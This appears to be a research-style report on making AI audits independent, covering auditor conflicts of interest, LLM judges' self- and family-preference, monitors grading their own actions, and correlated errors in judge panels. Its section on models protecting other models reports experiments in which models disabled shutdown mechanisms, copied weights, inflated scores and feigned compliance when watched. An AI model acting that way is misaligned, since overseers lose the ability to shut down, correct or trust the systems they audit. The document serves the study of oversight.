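Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

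The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or back-checks would achieve without the other. It also took place under a regulator that could punish polluters, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest reports, but the White House accord has no equivalent regulator.

Assignment and payment would be simple to copy in an AI audit. A central body could draw the audit firm and its agent by lot and pay for both, including the agent's usage. Back-checks need more adaptation because every plant has a pollution level to measure, while a small random sample of transcripts will usually contain no violations. Back-checkers would have to focus on transcripts the agent had flagged and on known violations. They would also sometimes disagree about what counts as a violation, which is less of a problem when measuring smoke.

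### Safeguards for frontier AI auditors

Most proposals for frontier AI would change less than the Gujarat experiment did. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them and offer no reward that depends on the findings. It also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

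Brundage and colleagues add rules for individuals. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. People who move between developers and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period. Since few people have the necessary expertise, a developer's recent employees could still work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks.

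Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for revenue. They doubt that a threshold as low as the 10% or 15% of annual fees often used in other professions would work in an industry with so few companies. A firm whose only clients were the six companies in the accord, all paying the same, would get almost 17% of its revenue from each.

Disclosure rules can miss conflicts of interest even when the evaluators are people. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist question on whether evaluators simultaneously work for the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct answer to the question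 was still "No". Readers could learn of the conflict, as Bak-Coleman did, only because METR disclosed more than the question required. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the Forum's twelve members share donors and staff with each other and with the AI industry.

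The clauses Bak-Coleman quotes concern people and organisations. For an agent, the auditor should also disclose who trained the model, who hosts it, who can change it, and whether the auditee provides it free or at a discount. A cooling-off period makes little sense for a model, because its ties to its developer don't fade with time.

Payment is harder to reform. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect future work to depend on it. They list several alternatives to having the auditee pay, including payment by insurers or business customers, a pool run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But evidence on these alternatives is limited, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet.

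Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. This would make an auditor less dependent on a single client. But developers as a group would still be paying, and pooling the money doesn't by itself stop each developer from choosing its own auditor. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random solved the problem of choice.

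Public auditors would avoid commercial pressure but could face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House. The White House negotiated the accord with the developers and has an interest in its success.

### What the accord leaves undefined

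Desai (2026) criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* for requiring independent assessments without specifying who may conduct them, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the accord required accreditation. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which also sells audits, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He also argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

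This commercial interest is a reason to be sceptical of the remedy, since accreditation may not be the best way to secure independence. It matters less for the complaint, which anyone can check against the commitments. The relevant commitment in Stan's list is only to hire an external auditor. A developer could apparently meet it by hiring a firm that ran the developer's own model on the developer's own servers.

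### Whether it helps that an agent has no career

An agent has two advantages over a human auditor: it can't negotiate for a job with the company it is auditing, and it doesn't need to be invited back. But the audit firm still has a fee to protect, and it decides what to do with the agent's results. It could run the agent five times and report only the most favourable run. To prevent this, the firm should register its method in advance and keep a log of every run for someone else to inspect.

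The agent's developer has even more at stake than the audit firm, including its sales and its freedom to release new models. It could bias an agent unintentionally, for instance by training it to avoid criticism the company considers unfair. There appears to be no public case of a developer deliberately making a model lenient in audits, but outsiders would struggle to detect one.

The stronger argument for agents is that auditors can test them for bias in ways that don't work on people. An agent can judge the same transcripts twice, once under the auditee's name and once under a competitor's, without remembering the first reading. The result applies only to the version and instructions that the auditor tested, so it is of little use if the auditee can change either afterwards. An agent could well be more independent than a person whom the auditee chose and paid, provided that it runs on the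 auditor's machines and a central pool covers its costs. If the auditee supplies and hosts the agent, it would probably be less independent than that person, who can at least notice the pressure and resign.

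## Testing whether an agent favours its own model family

Auditors who run an agent on their own machines can stop the auditee from changing it, but they can't undo the agent's training. An agent from the same model family as the system under audit may still grade that system too generously. This is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate output from itself or its model family higher than it deserves.

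*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential early studies of self-preference, both from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own text. Wataoka and colleagues attributed it to familiarity, because models gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict.

### Justified and harmful preference

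A judge that rates its own answers higher may be right to do so. To find out, researchers need to determine which answers are correct without relying on the judge.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models as judges on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers could be checked automatically. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, and saw every pair in both orders. Much of the judges' preference for their own answers was justified. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer.

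When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other one was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of cases in maths and 73% in factual questions. This is called harmful preference. Such cases were rare because a strong model makes few mistakes, but they are the ones an auditor is looking for. In an audit, an agent with harmful preference would, for example, judge a transcript harmless even though it showed a related model copying credentials.

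### Ways of measuring self-preference

Published figures are hard to compare because researchers calculate self-preference in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | comparisons in which the judge chose its own output ÷ all comparisons involving its own output | Counts justified preference as bias |
| Harmful preference | cases in which the judge chose its own wrong answer ÷ cases in which its own answer was wrong and the other was right | An unsure judge also scores high |
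| Excess preference | rate of choosing its own wrong answers − rate of choosing another model's wrong answers to the same questions | Needs wrong answers of similar quality |
| Leniency ratio | share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passed ÷ average share for unrelated models' failures | Can be huge when the second share is tiny |
| Same-output gap | the judge's score for its own output − other judges' average score for that output | The other judges may be wrong |

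The win rate is the least useful measure because it doesn't account for how other judges rank the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put it first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competing answers, which was still higher than the other judges ranked it.

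Where no answer key exists, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's bias towards its own output by subtracting an independent "gold" judgement from the judge's score. The measure is only as reliable as the gold judgement, which in practice often comes from other language models.

### How much is only uncertainty

A judge that answered a question wrongly may lack the knowledge to grade anyone's answer to it. It might then choose its own wrong answer by guesswork rather than self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any preference for the replacement can't be self-preference, so they subtracted it from the judge's preference for its own answer to get the excess preference in the table.

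On factual questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, a difference of 19 percentage points.

Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, totalling 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction on average. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or the opposite bias. When GPT-4 compared news summaries, as in one of the 2024 studies, it favoured its own inferior summaries 18 points less than other models' inferior summaries on one of the two datasets.

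The remaining bias varies between models. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23 points on factual questions, and several of the larger Qwen models also kept a clear bias. Auditors would want to use large models, so the average may understate the bias they would face. But large models make few mistakes, so these estimates depend on small samples, such as 58 wrong answers for Llama 3.3 70B and 50 for Qwen2.5-72B. The replacement answers could also have been less persuasive than the judge's own, although Roytburg and colleagues got similar results with two stricter ways of choosing them.

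The correction matters because bias and low accuracy need different remedies. An agent that passes 43% of failures because it can't recognise them is a bad auditor even if it doesn't favour its own family. Replacing it with an equally weak agent from another family would achieve little, but a more capable agent from the same family might help. An accreditor therefore needs to measure bias separately from overall accuracy.

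### Evidence from yes-or-no criteria

In most of these experiments, a judge chose the better of two answers, whereas an auditor more often works through a checklist and decides whether each requirement is met. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closest to testing this kind of work. Twelve models graded one another's output against yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers calculated how often each judge marked a criterion as met when it was not.

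Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a program and predicts whether it would pass a particular test. The table gives the share of failures that each of four judges wrongly passed.

| Benchmark and judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
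| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 points |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1.3 points |
| IFEval, GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 | 7.0 points |
| IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 1.0 | −0.7 points |
| IFEval, Qwen3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.3 | 18.3 points |

Clear criteria evidently don't prevent self-preference, and the bias depends heavily on the task. Qwen3 235B showed no bias when grading code and a large bias when checking instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse. An accreditor therefore has to test the agent on the kind of material it will audit and can't rely on a bias score from a general benchmark.

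The ratios can also mislead. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is about 15 times Qwen3 235B's ratio on instructions, but the difference in percentage points is only twice as large. The difference matters more to an auditor because it shows how many extra failures will slip through. GPT-5's figure on IFEval is very uncertain because it comes from only 32 failures. Only two of the 12 judges had a statistically clear bias on that benchmark.

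GPT-5 was the best programmer in the group, so its rare mistakes could have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how accurately the 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest one. In a second check, they used only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, so difficulty explains some of the bias but not most of it.

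This seems to conflict with the finding that about 90% of self-preference comes from uncertainty. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and the leniency ratio adjusts for judges that are lenient towards everyone. Together, they suggest that once researchers account for difficulty, many judges have little bias and a few have a lot.

An auditor would rarely need a model to predict a test result, because it could run the test. So the code results are most relevant to criteria that no program can check, such as whether an agent knew it lacked permission to use a password.

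### Judges and their relatives

An auditing agent would usually grade the output of another model in its family rather than its own, and self-preference bias extends to those models. When grading code, GPT-5 wrongly passed failures by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference in four older families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using 9,312 judgements of paired answers. It first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On that measure Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were poor. It then compared how much support each family's answers received from judges in the same family and from unrelated judges. On this second measure all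 four families showed a bias, with judges supporting their own family's answers by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more than unrelated judges did.

The medical experiment found a similar pattern in newer models. Ansari and colleagues had AI models rank answers to 620 questions from practising doctors, without telling them which model had written each answer. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was 1.27 places when they compared model families instead of single models.

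Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The simple check of showing an agent the same transcripts under two developers' names can detect favouritism based on the name, but it would probably miss most self-preference, which seems to depend on the text itself.

Researchers disagree about what in the text causes judges to favour their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and that adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability caused the effect. Pombal and colleagues found that predictability explained less. On code, judges still favoured their own output among the most predictable texts, and the bias was stronger when they recognised the output as their own.

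Both ranking experiments concern the quality of text. A model may write in the style it considers best and then reward that style when it judges. There is less room for this kind of favouritism when the question is whether an agent copied a password, but style could easily affect an agent that has to decide whether a developer's written safety argument is convincing. The medical rankings also lack a correct answer to compare against, because the doctors' review was incomplete.

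*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely in situations involving children, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures in models from their own family. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception when it judged alone, and it also agreed least with human graders.

Models can also be related without sharing a developer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines judges related to the model that generated training data for the model being graded. The judge and the data generator could be the same model, one could inherit from the other, or both could belong to the same family. Judges favoured the models trained on related data, and Li and colleagues describe this bias as harder to detect than those found earlier.

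Suppose a developer trains a small monitor on thousands of verdicts written by Claude. An auditor who picks Claude as an outside judge would be using the model the monitor learned from, even though the two systems come from different companies. The auditor should ask which models produced the monitor's training data and treat them all as part of the monitor's family. If the developer doesn't know or won't answer, the auditor can't assume that any judge is unrelated to the monitor.

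### Agents that review their own actions

Developers sometimes ask an agent to assess the safety of an action it has just taken. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the same action twice, once in a new conversation and once as a follow-up in the conversation where it occurred.

The models were more lenient when they judged their work in the original conversation than in a new one. In one experiment, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code that hidden instructions had led them to write. In another, the chance that a working piece of code received a higher rating than a broken one fell from 99% in a new conversation to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 in the original one.

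Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its bias. The bias depended on whether the code appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. It was much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers inserted another model's action in the same place. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

That last result matters for audits because monitors are usually tested on stored examples. A monitor that reviews its own agent's actions could do well on such a test and much worse in use. An auditor should therefore test it on actions the same model has just taken, in the format the developer uses. The experiments were short and fairly simple, so the size of the effect in long, realistic tasks is unknown.

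This leniency can easily be removed by giving the action to the judge in a new conversation. The same remedy applies to an auditing agent that checks its own findings, although it does not remove the model's blind spots.

### A test with two judges

An accreditor could measure family bias by comparing the auditing agent, from model family A, with a second judge from an unrelated family B. Agents from each family supply a set of transcripts that contain known violations, and both judges grade every transcript without seeing who produced it. The accreditor then counts how many violations in each set each judge wrongly passes as harmless. The rates below are made up.

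| Judge | Family A's failures wrongly passed | Family B's failures wrongly passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent (family A) | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Second judge (family B) | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

The auditing agent is 8 points more lenient towards its own family. But the second judge also passes more of family A's failures, which suggests that those are slightly harder to spot. Subtracting its gap removes that difference in difficulty:

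**Bias = (18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6 percentage points**

A difference of six percentage points can change the result of an audit. Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 78 of the 100 violations, while its developer claims it catches at least 90. If the auditing agent overlooks 12 of the 22 violations that the monitor missed, it counts 88 violations and calculates a detection rate of 78 out of 88, or 89%, so the monitor narrowly fails. If the agent overlooks 18 of the 22, it calculates 78 out of 82, or 95%, and the monitor passes. This is the worst case, because the monitor also missed every violation that the agent overlooks. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, the agent's estimate would stay close to 78%.

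The second judge may favour family B, in which case the 6 points are the sum of both judges' biases. The accreditor can separate the two biases by adding a third judge from an unrelated family C. Suppose this judge passes 13% of A's failures and 9% of B's, a gap of 4 points. If it favours neither A nor B, the auditing agent's own bias is 8 − 4 = 4 points, and the second judge accounts for the other 2.

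Differences in skill can also look like bias. In the example, both judges pass 10% of family B's failures, so they seem about equally accurate. But an unbiased agent that overlooked twice as many violations as the second judge would pass 24% of one set and 20% of the other. Its gap would be 4 points instead of 2, and the test would report a 2-point bias that doesn't exist. The accreditor can reduce this error by choosing judges of similar accuracy and having agents from both families commit the same violations on the same tasks, so that neither set is harder.

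The test also needs many failures. With 200 from each family, a measured bias of 6 points has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the true bias could be zero. The accreditor would need roughly 950 from each family for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size, though probably somewhat fewer because both judges grade the same transcripts. Serious violations are too rare for an accreditor to collect that many from ordinary logs, so it would have to stage most of them. That is expensive for a single audit but reasonable if the accreditor can use the same secret set to test many agents.

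### Models that protect other models

An agent that was equally lenient towards every AI system would show no bias on this test, because its leniency would cancel out in the subtraction. There is some reason to worry about such general leniency. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted to protect another model from being shut down. They had not been asked to do this and had only learned about their past interactions with the other model. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied the other model's weights to another server. Rates of such behaviour reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other model had been cooperative.

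Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways models protect each other. Of these, inflated scores would damage an audit most directly. Why models do this is unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be copying the behaviour from human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

An auditing agent that reads anonymous transcripts has no history with the models in them, so it may be less inclined to protect them. But it could still infer that a bad report might lead a developer to withdraw a model. An accreditor could test for this by having the agent grade the same failures twice, first with no mention of consequences and then after learning that the developer will shut the model down if it fails. If the agent passes more failures the second time, it is probably protecting the model. Finding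 no difference would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because some models in the experiments pretended to comply when they expected to be watched.

### Remedies

The obvious way to avoid family bias is to choose an agent from an unrelated family, provided the auditor can establish which families are unrelated. Hiding the models' names does very little to reduce the bias. A scoring guide does not reliably reduce it on questions of quality either. When Ansari and colleagues removed theirs, the bias rose only from 1.22 to 1.26 places.

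Yes-or-no criteria reduce self-preference compared with asking which of two outputs is better. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges graded outputs separately than when they compared them directly. This is a reason to ask in an audit whether an agent used a credential it had no permission to use, rather than which of two agents behaved more safely.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces a judge's bias towards its own family. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction for uncertainty and found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that extra reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least as accurate on IFEval, but no less biased. Reasoning may mostly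 help a judge find the right answer, which would reduce mistakes of every kind without making it treat its own family like the others.

A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the leniency ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4, but the panel was still much too lenient. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be statistically clear.

Pombal and colleagues also reduced the bias by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. That is sensible for a benchmark, which is still useful without a few of its questions. An auditor can't drop a suspected violation because two agents disagree about it. It can, however, use the disagreement to decide which transcripts a person should read first.

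## Measuring how much a second agent or a panel adds

An auditing agent that doesn't favour its own model family can still miss the same violations as the monitor. Some violations are hard for any reader to see, such as a theft that an agent spreads over forty harmless-looking steps. Models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways. Both causes produce shared errors, which limit how much a second reviewer can add.

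### The chance that both miss

Suppose the monitor misses a share pA of violations and the auditing agent misses a share pB. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given violation is pA·pB. If each misses 10% of violations, that chance is 1%.

To allow for overlap, let a variable for each system equal 1 when it misses a violation and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of the two variables is the chance that both equal 1, minus pA·pB. Their correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)). Rearranging gives the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to audits:

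**Chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))**

If the monitor and the agent each miss 10% of violations and their misses have a correlation of 0.44, both miss the same violation about 5% of the time (0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09). The agent therefore catches only about half of the violations that the monitor missed. If its errors were unrelated to the monitor's, it would catch 90% of them.

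Overlap of this size can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 85 of the 100 violations, so the developer's claim of 90% is false. The agent recognises 90 of the 100, and its misses have the same correlation of 0.44 with the monitor's. Both miss about 6 violations, so the agent recognises only 9 of the monitor's 15 misses. The monitor caught the other 81 violations that the agent recognises, so the agent calculates a detection rate of 81 out of 90, or 90%, and passes the monitor.

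Adding more agents helps less than their number suggests. If n reviewers have the same miss rate p and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average miss is p(1 − p)/n, multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller panel of independent reviewers gives the size of that panel:

**Effective number of reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

For nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44, this is 9 ÷ 4.52, or about 2. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

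The effective number measures statistical precision, and it shows why an auditor shouldn't count votes as separate observations. If nine agents read the same 29 transcripts, the auditor still has 29 observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), counting every vote separately made one system look significantly better than another, but counting each test case once did not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also point out that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that a few judges could replace the panel.

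### Nine judges worth about two

The correlation of 0.44 is realistic for judges from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Three of the datasets test reasoning about short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each and took the majority label of 100 human annotators per item as the right answer. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and the right answers are fixed.

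Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective judges | Simulated independent panel | Actual panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
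| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel lost between 7 and 22 percentage points to shared errors and never clearly beat its best member. But an auditor couldn't simply switch to the best judge, because finding it requires a test with known answers, and the best judge differed between datasets.

Unanimous answers were also much less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. An auditor who clears every transcript that nine agents call harmless could therefore miss many violations, although the error rate in an audit would depend on how common and how obvious the violations were.

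People disagreed about many of the MNLI labels, but allowing for this in the simulation explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Difficulty could still be a cause, because the items that people disagree about may not be the ones that models get wrong.

Rewording the question, reordering the labels or changing the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4 to 6 independent ones, so people share errors too, but apparently fewer than the judges do.

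### Whether better vote-counting helps

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. One established method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from agreement among the judges' votes. Another gives more weight to judges that were accurate on cases with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

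Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan had more success in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Their method learns which judges tend to agree when the right answer is yes, and which tend to agree when it is no. Suppose two of three agents usually agree about harmless transcripts but disagree about violations. If those two report a violation and the third doesn't, a majority vote finds a violation, but the agreement between the first two suggests that the transcript is harmless.

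With ten judges from four developers rating search results, toxic content and summaries, the better of the two models of this kind was 7 to 10 points more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence. So Kohli's negative result doesn't apply to every way of counting votes. But an auditor would need enough transcripts to learn the patterns, and the patterns could change with the next model version.

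If every judge gives the wrong answer, any counting method that picks one of their answers will also be wrong. Chen (2026) therefore argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the most important number for a panel is the share of cases on which all its members fail.

### Dependence within and across model families

Choosing an agent from another model family helps avoid shared errors, but usually only a little. The table gives the average correlation between the errors of two models.

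| Source and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

If these figures carried over to audits, using a second system from a different model family would barely reduce the number of violations that both systems miss. If each system misses 10% of violations, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.44 to 0.39 reduces the share that both miss from 5.0% to 4.5%.

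The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs also varies by task. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured dependence differently, as the link between two judges' verdicts that remains after accounting for the right answer. On toxic content, dependence was 0.44 to 0.57 within three families and 0.30 across families. On summaries, two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on each other than models from different families were.

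In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges on MNLI fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

Capability seems to affect how correlated two models' errors are at least as much as model family does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across 349 models, that two models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but also that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The average was 0.07 between frontier models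 and small open-weight ones.

This low correlation could make a weak model surprisingly useful as a second reviewer. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of violations and a small model misses 34%, which was the small models' average error rate on RewardBench. With a correlation of 0.07, about 4.4% of violations would escape both. If the second reviewer missed only 10% but had a correlation of 0.44, slightly more would escape, about 5.0%. The small model would presumably raise many more false alarms, which someone would have to sort through. Its votes might also lower a panel's accuracy, since the three frontier models reached 93.3% together and a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%.

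All these figures compare judges that answer the same question separately, while an auditor may also check another system's reasoning. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to this kind of auditing. Two model roles quoted evidence for or against a claim, and an auditor model decided what each quotation established. Replacing a Qwen auditor with a Gemma one of similar size changed the share of correct verdicts only slightly, from 79% to 77%. The replacement also didn't make the system's errors more independent of a single Qwen judge's errors. The models were fairly small and worked without extended reasoning, so frontier agents might behave differently.

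### What reliability engineering says about shared failures

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, Knight and Leveson examined 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had proposed that programs can fail together without sharing code because some inputs are hard and different programmers get the same ones wrong.

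Safety engineers account for such failures by estimating the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. For example, two pumps in the same basement may wear out at different times, but a flood stops both at once. Adding a third pump there helps if the others wear out, but not if the basement floods.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to an auditor and an auditee. With probability γ, something that the two share causes both to miss a fault. One example is an instruction hidden in a transcript that deceives every model in a family. Another is a log-reading tool that cuts off long records, so that neither system sees the end. When there is no common cause, each reviewer misses independently with probability q. The formulas are:

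- **Miss rate of one reviewer:** γ + (1 − γ)q
- **Chance that all k reviewers miss:** γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As the panel grows, qᵏ shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same. A miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44 give a γ of about 4.6%. Under this model, adding reviewers with the same shared weakness cannot reduce the share of escaped faults below γ.

The corresponding beta factor is 4.6 ÷ 10, or 46%. Under the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, the expected beta factor for diverse programmable electronics is only about 0.5% to 5%. The comparison is rough because the 46% comes from judges of short texts, but it suggests that using models from seven families gives far less protection than engineers expect from diverse equipment.

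### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal a common blind spot

The minimum of 4.6% depends on an assumption that data from pairs of reviewers cannot test. A correlation between two reviewers shows how often they miss the same faults, but not whether there are faults that every possible reviewer would miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

They illustrate it with a rival model that has no common cause. In this model, each fault has its own difficulty, and most but not all reviewers may miss a very hard one. Both models have a 10% miss rate and the same correlation, but their predictions for larger panels differ greatly.

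| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, common-cause model | All miss, difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Going from two reviewers to nine eliminates four-fifths of the remaining misses under the difficulty model, but almost none under the common-cause model. The auditor has to test at least three reviewers together to tell the models apart.

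Real panels can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of their members would predict. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 maths problems, and on 17 of them (5.2%) every model failed. Standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and faulty answer keys might account for some of them. Still, the result is a reason not to use pairwise correlations to estimate how often a whole panel will fail.

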